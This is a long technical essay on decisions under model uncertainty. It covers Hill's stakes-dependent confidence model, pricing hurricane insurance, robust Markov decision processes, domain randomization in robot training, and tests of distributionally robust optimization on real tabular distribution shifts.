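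Hill illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. At least 990,000 are certainly blue and at least one is red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the advisers are right, its expected value is at least $9,989.90. A large bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Someone who relies only on what is certain has to allow for a 1% chance of red, which gives the large bet an expected loss of $100,000.

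It seems sensible to trust the advisers for the small bet but not for the large one. Maxmin over a fixed set cannot produce both choices, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 never changes whether the lowest expected payoff is above zero. The choices violate certainty independence, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Hill replaces it with a weaker axiom, under which lowering the stakes can make an uncertain option look better relative to a sure result, but never worse.

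### Confidence and caution as separate inputs

Hill's model has two parts. A confidence ranking is a nested family of sets of distributions, in which larger sets correspond to higher confidence. A person holds a judgement with a given level of confidence if it is true of every distribution in the corresponding set. The cautiousness coefficient, D, assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes, and higher stakes never lead to a smaller set. Maxmin then applies to the selected set. In terms of losses, the score of an option at stakes s is:

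*the highest E_P[loss] over all P in D(s).*

Suppose the screening operator's ranking has three ranges for q: 0.03 to 0.07, 0.01 to 0.18, and 0 to 0.40. The narrowest is close to the 95% range for sampling error in the 400 test cases. The middle one also includes the 12% rate of unusual cases at the earlier site. The operator has low confidence that q is below 0.10, because that is true throughout only the narrowest range, and high confidence that q is below one half, because that is true throughout all three.

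Suppose a shop, a bank and a hospital use the same system with the same evidence, but a loss of 1 is worth $100 to the shop, $50,000 to the bank and $1 million to the hospital. The stakes are the largest loss any available option can cause in one case, which is 0.20 of these amounts. The operator uses the narrowest range for stakes below $1,000, the middle range up to $100,000, and the widest range above that.

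| User | Stakes | Highest q | Full automation | Partial review | Full human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $20 | 0.07 | **0.0233** | 0.0342 | 0.05 |
| Bank | $10,000 | 0.18 | 0.0442 | **0.0408** | 0.05 |
| Hospital | $200,000 | 0.40 | 0.086 | 0.054 | **0.05** |

*Worst-case expected loss, before conversion to dollars; bold marks the choice.*

With a single fixed set, all three users would have to make the same choice.

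Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the two parts also separate belief from caution, which a single set combines. Ann and Bob are betting on an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, with $1 billion at stake. Ann allows for any proportion of black balls, and Bob only for proportions between 25% and 75%. In Hill's model, they can have the same confidence ranking but different cautiousness coefficients. Hill proves that if two people share a ranking and a utility function, one is more averse to ambiguity than the other exactly when that person's coefficient selects a set at least as large at every level of stakes.

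An observer can recover both parts from someone's behaviour only by seeing choices at several levels of stakes, since choices at one level reveal only one set. The separation also has a gap when a designer builds a new ranking for each problem, because Hill's ranking only puts sets in order. If it contains every range centred on 0.05, it is the same ranking whether the operator tested 40 cases or 4,000, and the coefficient has to reflect the whole difference in evidence. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) closes this gap by tying labels such as "medium confidence" to a standard of evidence that the decision maker uses for every problem. If the evidence is poor, even the widest range from the data may earn only a "medium" label.

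### What counts as the stakes

Hill's 2013 model measures the stakes of each option by its worst possible consequence. Automation can lose $200,000 on a case, so the hospital evaluates it with the widest range. Partial review can lose only $90,000, so the middle range applies and its worst-case expected loss is 0.0408. The hospital now chooses partial review instead of full review.

Each definition has a drawback. Measuring stakes option by option means assuming that q could be 0.40 when evaluating automation but no more than 0.18 when evaluating partial review, although both options would face the same cases. Measuring them over the whole list makes the choice depend on options the hospital rejects. If the list had only partial and full review, the stakes would be $90,000 and the hospital would choose partial review. Adding automation raises the stakes to $200,000, and the hospital switches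 to full review.

Hill lists other possible measures of the stakes, including the best possible consequence and the largest difference between two options' results in any one state. Hill answers the objection that stakes are ambiguous by saying that the proposal is a family of models. Each definition of stakes gives a different model with its own testable pattern of choices, and all of the models keep belief separate from caution. That is a good answer for a theorist, but a designer still has to pick a definition. The worst possible consequence is a crude measure for medical systems because almost every option could end in a death, so nearly all decisions would be put at the same level.

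The size of the stakes also depends on whether they are counted per decision or in total. The shop has $20 at stake in each email, but over a million emails a year the total could reach $20 million. A designer who counts stakes case by case could justify a narrow set for almost any high-volume system.

### Consistency across levels

A person whose standards change with the stakes may make inconsistent choices. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes an urn from which someone has seen 15 draws, nine of them black. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is favourable if more than 40% of the balls are black. The person might reasonably accept this bet but be undecided about one 100,000 times as large. Yet if the bet grew in steps, each adding $15 to the possible win and $10 to the possible loss, they might also prefer each new bet to the one before it. After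 99,999 steps they would hold the large bet they were undecided about.

This version of the model applies the unanimity standard to the selected set, so some preferences stay unsettled. Hill keeps the usual consistency conditions only where preferences are settled. The person can therefore accept every small step without having to prefer the large bet to no bet.

That removes the contradiction but not the practical danger. An operator could automate one site after another, judging each addition minor, and end up with a system they would have rejected as a single proposal. The danger is greatest if stakes depend on the difference between two options, because every step is then equally small. If stakes depend on the largest total loss, they rise with each step, and the operator eventually needs more confidence to continue.

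Hill describes two ways to choose when a decision cannot wait and there is no settled preference. One relies only on judgements held with enough confidence, as maxmin over the selected set does. The other uses every belief, including hunches. For the hospital, the second way would mean following the best guess of 5% and automating, which defeats the purpose of raising the standard.

Hill also answers the charge that such a person would accept a "Dutch book", a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens. Every set in a nested family contains the smallest set, so no bet the person accepts has a negative expected value under any distribution in the smallest set. The bets together therefore cannot lose in every state. The proof holds even if the person will pay less per dollar of winnings as the stakes rise. It does not cover sequences of choices in which new information arrives. For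 those, Hill relies on other replies in the literature and on the view that coping with severe uncertainty matters more than the difficulties.

### Pricing hurricane insurance

Roussos and colleagues applied Hill's approach to insurance, where companies buy forecasts from firms that run many hurricane models. One leading firm uses 13, some based on incompatible theories of why hurricane activity rises and falls. The usual practice is to average the models, weighted by how well they reproduce past hurricanes. But the record contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major, and different scoring rules can give different weights. Some insurers told the researchers they distrust the average and multiply it by a safety factor, which they have no principled way to choose.

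The researchers' worked example uses ten invented model outputs and one contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold $100,000 in capital, which costs 5% a year, so the lowest acceptable price is $5,000 plus $100,000 times the probability of a strike.

The researchers built the nested ranges by starting with the best-scoring model, at 0.70%, and adding the others in order of score. They assigned low confidence to ranges based on up to four models, medium to those based on five to eight, and high to those based on nine or ten. They had first put the boundary for high confidence at eight models, but moved it because the eighth was built for a different region. At each confidence level, the insurer uses the narrowest range available. The contract was the insurer's whole business but put no lives at risk, so the researchers rated the stakes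 as moderately high, which called for medium confidence.

| Method | Probability used | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

*Prices for the single contract. The high-confidence price follows from the same formula.*

The example contains no record of actual losses, so it cannot show that the gap between $5,760 and $6,440 is money lost to unjustified caution, as Roussos and colleagues regard it. Doubling the average is excessive only if the true figure lies within the range of the invented models, none of which goes above 0.92%.

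Some climate scientists argue that large climate models share so many assumptions that agreement between them adds little confidence, and that the full range of their results shows only which outcomes nobody should dismiss. If they are right, even the widest range deserves low confidence. A high-stakes decision then needs a range wider than any the models support, though the models offer little basis for deciding how much wider.

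Hill suggests that a decision maker might use a 95% interval for a part in a smelting plant and a 99.9% interval for the same part in a nuclear reactor. These intervals account only for sampling error, so the screening operator has to base its wider sets on evidence about other sites.

### Tests of rules that rank distributions

Simulated bets offer some evidence that starting with a wide set of priors can reduce profits. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis had computer players bet on a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. Players saw four new tosses before each of 1,000 bets and could abstain. One player started with a single prior that treated every bias as equally likely. The others started with a wide set of priors and used nine different decision rules. The single-prior player had significantly higher average profits over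 all the biases tested, and no other player beat it at any of them. Even a few tosses carried useful information, and the players with sets were slower to act on it.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, then tested a rule called Alpha Cut, which compares how probable each distribution in the set made the evidence. It discards any distribution whose figure is below a chosen fraction, here 75%, of the highest. This should make the set shrink faster, but the player using Alpha Cut earned about as much as one that kept the whole set, and less overall than the single-prior player.

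Alpha Cut also led to a sure loss in a modified game. After three heads and one tail, the player considered two tickets, one paying 1 on heads and the other paying 1 on tails, each priced at 0.60. The player's probability of heads ranged from 74% to 98% for the first ticket and from 4% to 28% for the second. The player bought both, paying 1.20 for a certain return of 1. The two ranges do not overlap, which cannot happen with Hill's nested sets.

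Neither study tested Hill's model. The amounts at risk were small and similar in every game, so Hill's rule could have used a narrow set throughout, or even a single distribution. The coin's bias also never changed during a test, which favours players who trust past data. The results are a good reason to avoid wide sets for frequent, low-stakes decisions in a stable environment, which Hill's rule already allows.

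### Design-basis hazards

Engineers have long designed for more severe events where failure would do more harm. Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake-resistant buildings, recommends designing ordinary buildings to avoid collapse in an earthquake of a strength expected about once in 475 years. For nuclear power plants, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets a target that natural hazards more severe than the plants are designed to withstand safely should occur no more than once in 10,000 years.

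This practice resembles Hill's rule but adjusts a different quantity. An engineer who moves from a 475-year to a 10,000-year earthquake guards against a rarer event but still relies on the same estimate of how often earthquakes occur. Hill's rule adjusts how confident the engineer should be in that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the "10,000-year" earthquake might really occur every 2,000 years.

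Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, separates the two quantities by having an insurer choose both the highest probability of ruin it will accept and how confident it must be that the true probability is no higher. In one example, to keep its probability of ruin below 0.2%, the insurer needs about $10 million in capital if it must allow for three competing estimates of its losses, and $8 million if it trusts one of them.

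Standard insurance practice doesn't use the stakes to set either how rare an event to guard against or how much confidence to require in the estimates. Bradley points out that the usual limit on the probability of ruin doesn't depend on the size of the losses and benefits. British insurers have to limit ruin to once in 200 years, although Roussos and colleagues count at most 120 years of usable hurricane records. A nuclear regulator could vary both settings, requiring plants to be designed for rarer events and requiring more confidence in the estimates of how rare those events are.

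### Who should set the level of caution

Someone still has to choose the cautiousness coefficient. Hill replies that this choice is a value judgement, comparable to an attitude to risk, and that identifying it as one is an advantage. Experts can supply the confidence ranking, and policy makers can decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires. Bradley divides the work in the same way. This lets a regulator make the choice once for a whole class of decisions instead of arguing about a radius for each system, though the choice itself is no easier.

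In the hurricane example, the insurer sets its own level of caution, which is reasonable because it holds enough capital to pay the claim in full and mostly risks its own money. But a company that sells a screening system to a hospital may save on reviewers while patients suffer from the system's mistakes, so it has a reason to describe the stakes as low. Roussos and colleagues suggest that, for public policy, political debate might settle the right level of caution. For the hospital, a regulator or another body answerable to patients should probably decide what counts as high stakes and how much confidence they require. That body should also hear about the downsides of caution, since patients wait longer when people review every scan.

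Leaving the confidence ranking entirely to the designer would weaken this arrangement. Ending the bank's middle range at 0.15 instead of 0.18 changes the choice from partial review to automation, and the evidence may not clearly favour either limit. Hill notes that experts asked for a single range of probabilities have to trade accuracy against precision, and that their values can influence the answer. The same can happen when a designer decides where medium confidence ends. An independent reviewer should therefore check the ranges as well as the coefficient, and the designer should fix both before calculating which option they lead to.

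## Decisions made over many steps

In the examples so far, operators made one choice and applied it to cases that did not affect each other. A robot crossing a warehouse makes a long series of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Small errors in its model can add up, and so can the caution meant to guard against them.

### The robust Bellman update

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a multi-step task by its states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

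The value v(s) of a state is the highest return available from it. If p(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

*v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)].*

In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that p belongs to an uncertainty set P(s, a), and nature picks the worst member:

*v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)].*

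Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points and a stuck robot is worth nothing. The robot loses 2 points for taking the short route and 4 for the long one. On either route it gets stuck 1% of the time according to the nominal model, but the true chance could be as high as 6% on the short route and 2% on the long one. Without discounting, the short route is better under the nominal model, by 97 to 95. In the worst case the long route is better, by 94 to 92, so the robust policy takes it. The update then sets the current state's value to 94, and the calculation for every earlier state starts from that lowered figure.

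A computer can start with any guess for the values and apply the update repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it by at least a factor of 100.

### Rectangular sets and compounding caution

The robust update lets nature choose separately for each state and action. Researchers call a set that permits this rectangular, because it combines the separate sets in the way a rectangle combines a range of widths with a range of heights. (Epstein and Schneider's method for avoiding reversals of preference relies on a similar structure.)

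With a rectangular set, one policy is best from every starting state, so an operator has no reason to abandon it partway through. Grand-Clément shows that such a policy may not exist for other sets. For those sets, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

The price of this convenience is that nature can do its worst at every step. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of failing on each of 100 steps:

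| What nature may do | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 1% failure at every step | 37% |
| Raise failure to 2% at any ten steps | 33% |
| Raise failure to 2% at every step | 13% |

A rectangular set that allows 2% at each step leads to the last row. Whether that is too cautious depends on the cause of the error. A worn wheel could easily double the failure rate everywhere, in which case 13% is the right figure to plan for. If the errors come from separate estimates for separate parts of the building, they are very unlikely to all reach their limits together, so 13% is too cautious. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) make this criticism of rectangular sets in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*.

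Guarantees based on rectangular sets can also fail to account for what a robot could learn. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot must choose between two doors ten times. One leads to a charger and the other to a dead end, but the robot does not know which. If it tries a door at random and remembers the result, it averages 9.5 successes, compared with 5 if it tosses a coin every time. A set that is rectangular across states and actions also includes the possibility that both doors lead to dead ends, so the guaranteed number of successes falls to zero.

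A weaker form of rectangularity lets nature choose separately for each state but keeps the links between actions in the same state. The update remains solvable, but the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes. Grand-Clément points out that such a policy could be hard to explain to doctors choosing treatments.

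### A radius for every state and action

A designer with recorded transitions needs a radius for each combination of state and action. The usual measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is at most 2. With S states, A actions and n recorded transitions for each combination, the standard radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

*√((2/n) ln(S × A × 2^S / δ)).*

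The sets then all contain their true probabilities simultaneously with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. With 20 states, 4 actions, 100 transitions for each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.65.

Nature can move half of this amount, a probability of about 0.33, from good next states to the worst one. If one of the 20 states is "stuck" and a step normally leads there 1% of the time, nature can raise that to about 34%. The guaranteed chance of completing ten steps without getting stuck is then less than 2%.

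The factor 2^S appears because the proof bounds the error for every possible group of next states. Increasing the number of states from 20 to 200 raises the data needed for a radius of 0.65 from 100 transitions to about 700 for each combination of state and action. There are also ten times as many combinations, so the total rises from 8,000 transitions to about 560,000. This radius covers only sampling error, so it does not protect against a lasting shift.

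*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russel, 2019) first replaces the Hoeffding radius with a Bayesian one. The designer chooses a prior over transition probabilities, updates it with the data, and draws many possible sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The average of the draws becomes the nominal distribution, and the radius is the smallest that includes the required share of them. For 95% confidence over 80 combinations, that share is 1 − 0.05/80, or about 99.94%. The resulting set, called a credible set, can be much smaller than a Hoeffding set if the prior contains real knowledge, for example that stock levels fall by the amount customers buy.

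### Fitting the set to the policy

Credible sets are still larger than necessary, because a guarantee for one policy does not require the set to contain the true transition probabilities. Suppose a robot has passed a junction 100 times, ending up on the left path 49 times, on the right path 50 times and stuck once. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible set for this junction alone has an L1 radius of about 0.20. Most of that radius reflects doubt about left versus right, which doesn't affect the return because both paths are equally good. But the worst case in the set uses the whole radius to make getting stuck more likely, which raises the chance to about 12%. Calculating a limit on that chance directly from the same prior and data gives 95% confidence that it is below 4.6%. If the robot passes the junction ten times, the guaranteed chance of getting through every time is 28% with the credible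 set and 63% with the direct limit.

Petrik and Russel's second method uses this idea. If the designer knew the value of each next state, the set would need to contain only one distribution with a low enough expected value. But the values depend on the robust policy, which depends on the set. Their algorithm, called RSVF, works around the circle:

1. Guess the values and build the smallest set that gives a safe bound for them.
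2. Solve the robust MDP with that set, which produces new values.
3. If the set is not safe for the new values, add them to a list and build the smallest set that is safe for the whole list.
4. Repeat until the set is safe for the values it produces.

The loop may never end, so the conference version of the paper switches to credible sets after 100 rounds. The 95% confidence is conditional on the prior, so the method cannot provide guarantees that must hold without one.

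The researchers tested the sets on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. In the simplest test, a single action led to one of five states with known values. At a confidence level of 95%, a bound should fail about 5% of the time. Bounds from Hoeffding and credible sets never failed, which suggests they were too cautious, while RSVF's bounds failed at the intended 5% rate. Using the average probabilities without a set gave the closest estimates but no meaningful protection.

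In a full MDP called RiverSwim, with six states and an uninformative prior, credible sets gave only slightly tighter bounds than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF's bounds were significantly tighter than both. The second test was to control a growing population of an unwanted species. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, had found that RSVF's bounds in such a problem were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of two. None of the robust bounds failed in either MDP, so even RSVF was more cautious than its confidence level required. Russel and Petrik attribute this to rectangularity, the approximate construction of the sets, and the need to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among all the states.

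A simpler remedy keeps coverage and changes the shape of the set. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, prove that the shortfall of the guaranteed return from the best achievable guarantee is at most

*(largest span) / (1 − γ).*

The span is the greatest difference in expected value between any two distributions in the set for a single state and action. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the span by 100, so making the set slightly too wide in the wrong direction can cause a large loss of value. At the junction, the direction that matters is towards "stuck".

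Their method multiplies each difference in the L1 distance by a weight, with larger weights for next states whose values are unusually high or low. Moving probability to those states then uses up the radius faster. The designer then recalculates the radius to restore coverage. Finding the weights takes time proportional to the number of states, so the method adds little computation.

| Problem | Loss with equal weights | Loss with fitted weights |
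|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 |

*Gap between the best return under the nominal model and the guaranteed return, as a fraction of the former's size, for Bayesian L1 sets at 95% confidence.*

*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) shows how much the choice of set can change a guarantee from the same amount of data. With 100 transitions for each state and action in RiverSwim, the guaranteed return was 490 for a Hoeffding set, 2,278 for a credible set and 21,591 for a credible set with fitted weights. The average improvement was a factor of 2.8 for the Bayesian sets and 1.6 for sets that use no prior, but in the inventory problem the guarantee remained nearly useless. A low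 guaranteed return does not prove that the policy would perform badly.

### Limiting how often nature deviates

Mannor and colleagues drop rectangularity and limit the number of deviations from the nominal model, much as a budget of uncertainty does for a single decision. If each of 100 steps independently has a 4% chance of a raised failure rate, then by their formula a limit of ten deviations is enough with at least 95% probability. The robot can then plan for the 33% in the earlier table instead of the 13%. A worn wheel would cause more than ten deviations, because it affects every step.

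How hard it is to compute the best policy depends on when nature chooses the deviations. If nature must decide in advance which states will deviate, the problem is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line between two points. (It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.) If nature chooses along the way and the robot can see each deviation after it happens, the designer can add the number of remaining deviations, d, to the description of the state. Working backwards from the last step, the value of each action is the lower of its value under the nominal model with d deviations left and its worst value over the set with d − 1 left. A limit of ten deviations requires 11 values for each state and step instead of one, which is usually manageable. But this method relies on the robot recognizing deviations, and it may miss subtle ones, such as a slightly more slippery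 floor.

Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop over 100 days. It could stock 20 items and normally had about ten customers a day, but on rare days 20 arrived at once. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rush days performed about as well as the best policy for a shop that knew the probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rush days, or for one every day, did worse. The rushes were independent of one another, the case the limit was designed for.

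Other ways of linking nature's choices have helped less than researchers hoped. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones that a Bellman-type update can handle for all rewards. Some linked sets also work if the reward does not depend on the next state. But in those cases a rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case return as the linked set does, so the linked set does not reduce caution. A designer who wants less caution therefore has to add information to the state, as Mannor and colleagues do, or accept a harder computation.

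### Robots trained in randomized simulators

Robot designers often avoid these calculations by training a policy in many versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomization. For each version, they randomly sample properties such as friction, weight or camera position from ranges they have set. These ranges serve as an uncertainty set.

However, training usually maximizes the average return over the simulators, not the worst. If only 2% of the simulated floors are icy, a policy that always falls on ice loses little average return. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples near it. Some methods are closer to DRO. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes EPOpt, which concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, and another method that trains an opponent to push the robot off balance.

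Good average performance also does not ensure that a robot stays within a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy trained on them breaks the limit in the real environment. No choice of probabilities over those simulators would prevent this.

Designers have set the ranges in several ways. *Point Bridge* (2026) says that finding effective ranges often takes careful tuning and substantial human effort. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics was not enough. Its developers first had to build a better model of the motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain. OpenAI used automatic domain randomization for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. This method widens each range once the policy performs well enough within the current one.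 The range therefore depends on what the policy can handle, which may be more or less than deployment requires.

Other methods use real data to choose the distribution of simulators. SimOpt adjusts it until simulated movements match recorded ones, and BayRn adjusts it according to the robot's real-world performance. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a version that fits the distribution to existing records before training starts. All three can replace a guessed range with a narrower one supported by evidence, but only for conditions like those in the data.

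Recent experiments show that randomization ranges can be too wide as well as too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three settings for a walking robot. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so a single overall judgement would have hidden that the wide ranges made forward speed less accurate. The researchers had tuned the intermediate ranges for this robot, which gave them an advantage. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) likewise found that more randomization made driving policies more robust but eventually limited their performance. *Physical AI* adds that overly broad ranges can produce cautious policies without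 fixing the failures that occur in deployment.

Randomizing more conditions is different from widening the range of each one. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied the background, lighting, objects on the table, table height and camera position while training robot arms. Of the five, camera position and table height helped most, but varying all of them together gave the highest success rates, both in unfamiliar simulations and on real robots. A designer should probably vary everything likely to change in deployment, then use real data to set each range.

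So far, theory offers little help with that last step. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on how much performance a randomized policy can lose in the real world all assume a finite number of possible actions. Most robots can apply any force within a continuous range, so their designers must rely on tests.

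## Tests on real distribution shifts

The largest tests of DRO on real shifts use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it, such as a person's age or occupation. Census offices and hospitals collect the same facts in many places and years, so researchers can train a model on one population and measure its accuracy on another.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares robust and ordinary methods on real distribution shifts. The November 2024 version covers five data sets and 60,000 combinations of method and settings, and the August 2025 revision covers eight data sets and 90,000 combinations. In both versions, conditional shift was more common than covariate shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

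### Which kind of shift causes the loss

To separate the two kinds of shift, the researchers used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Nobody can compare how inputs relate to outcomes in two populations except for inputs that occur in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the source and target populations, the method therefore gives each input a weight proportional to

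*p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).*

This weight is high only where both probabilities are high, and the weighted inputs form a "shared distribution".

Suppose a diagnostic model moves from a hospital where 80% of patients are younger to one where 20% are. The formula gives a shared distribution that is half younger and half older patients. At the first hospital, the model's error rate is 5% for younger patients and 15% for older ones. At the second, the rates are 10% and 30%.

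| Mix of patients | Error rates within each age group | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old hospital | 7% |
| Shared | Old hospital | 10% |
| Shared | New hospital | 20% |
| New hospital | New hospital | 26% |

The error rate rises by 19 points in total. Changing the mix of patients adds 3 points at the first step and 6 at the last, which count as covariate shift under this method. The middle step keeps the mix fixed and adds 10 points, so conditional shift accounts for 53% of the increase. That share would be 37% if the comparison used the old hospital's mix of patients and 68% if it used the new hospital's.

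Real data have too many inputs for researchers to estimate p and q directly, so they train a classifier to predict which population a case came from and give the most weight to cases it classifies with low confidence.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the 2023 conference version of the study, report results for 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Conditional shift caused more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the share of mainly conditional shifts at 80%.) The researchers also picked out seven examples:

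| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
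| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

*R² measures how well a configuration's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target. The researchers created the last shift artificially by resampling.*

A low R² makes it hard to choose a model before deployment. For traffic accidents, accuracy in California barely predicted which configuration would do well in Oregon.

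The 87% figure counts only large losses, and many of the pairs are not independent because they share a source, so the figure is not an estimate for shifts in general. The change from 2010 to 2017 was mostly covariate shift. This matters because academic benchmarks under-represent the changes over time that are typical of industrial data, according to *TABRED* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025).

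Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shift is common in tabular data because the tables leave out relevant variables. In one of their group's case studies, a model trained on California data to predict employment did not use people's language, which affects employment differently in Puerto Rico. Adding language to the data improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico without the use of an uncertainty set.

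Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different conclusion about the causes. Across 15 tasks, a method's accuracy on the source population and the change in the overall rate of the outcome together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the target population. Changes in P(Y | X) had no clear relation to the drop in accuracy. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a change in the overall rate usually alters P(Y | X) as well. TableShift also pools easy and hard tasks, and a hard task tends to have low accuracy in both populations, which strengthens the correlation between source and target accuracy.

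### Robust methods against ordinary ones

TableShift's tasks range from predicting hospital readmissions to predicting who votes. The best tree model lost 1.25 points of accuracy when it predicted incomes in a new region, and 34.5 points when it predicted students' answers at new schools. None of the 19 methods the researchers tested consistently beat ordinary tree models. The methods included three forms of DRO: chi-squared DRO, a version that averages the loss over a fixed share of the worst cases, and group DRO, which minimizes the highest average loss of any named group.

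Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the source. A model that scores 80% on the source and 79% on the target has a smaller gap than one that scores 85% and 81%, yet it is worse on both. Reporting only the gap can therefore make a robust method look useful when it isn't.

In an earlier comparison, *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tested more than 340,000 model configurations on eight data sets and also found that tree models performed well on small subgroups.

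These comparisons changed both the training method and the type of model, because TableShift's DRO methods trained neural networks while the strongest ordinary methods used trees. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that separates the effects. The researchers varied the type of model, the distance measure, the radius and the way of choosing settings. The type of model mattered most, and trees performed far better than the other types. The effect of the uncertainty set differed between predicting income and predicting insurance coverage. DRO was unreliable even when the researchers scored each model by its accuracy in the state where it did worst.

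Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the full study, finding that the type of model and how its settings were tuned affected performance more than the set or its radius. An operator who replaces a tree model with a neural network in order to use DRO could easily lose more accuracy from the switch than DRO recovers.

### Why worst-case training gains so little

An uncertainty set can contain many distributions and still poorly represent the one that occurs. Namkoong reports that the worst-case distributions in the DRO models did not match real target states. Training tree models on the worst case from a Kullback-Leibler set raised the lowest accuracy over 50 target states, but overall accuracy dropped a lot because the models did worse in states that were never at risk.

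Conditional shift can also make a single good model impossible. Suppose most people with a certain age, job and education earn over $50,000 in California, but most such people in Puerto Rico earn less. A model given only those three facts must be wrong about most of these people in one of the two places. Adding a column for location can fix this problem, which remains however large the radius is.

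Errors in the training data cause a different problem, which *DORO* (2021) identified after finding that DRO performed poorly and unstably on large real data sets. DRO gives extra weight to cases with high losses, and mislabelled cases often have very high losses. Suppose 1,000 training cases include 50 unusual ones with a loss of 1 each, 10 mislabelled ones with a loss of 4 each, and 940 others with a loss of 0.1 each. The mislabelled cases make up 22% of the total loss in ordinary training. In training on only the worst 5% of cases, they make up half of the total loss, so much of the training goes toward fitting wrong labels.

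DORO leaves out a small share of the highest losses before calculating the worst case. Here, dropping the highest 1% removes all the mislabelled cases, and the 50 highest losses that remain are exactly those of the unusual cases. But if every label had been correct, the same rule would have dropped 10 of the 50 unusual cases the designer wanted to protect. The designer cannot tell from losses alone whether a case is an error or a member of a rare group, and so needs an independent estimate of how many labels are wrong.

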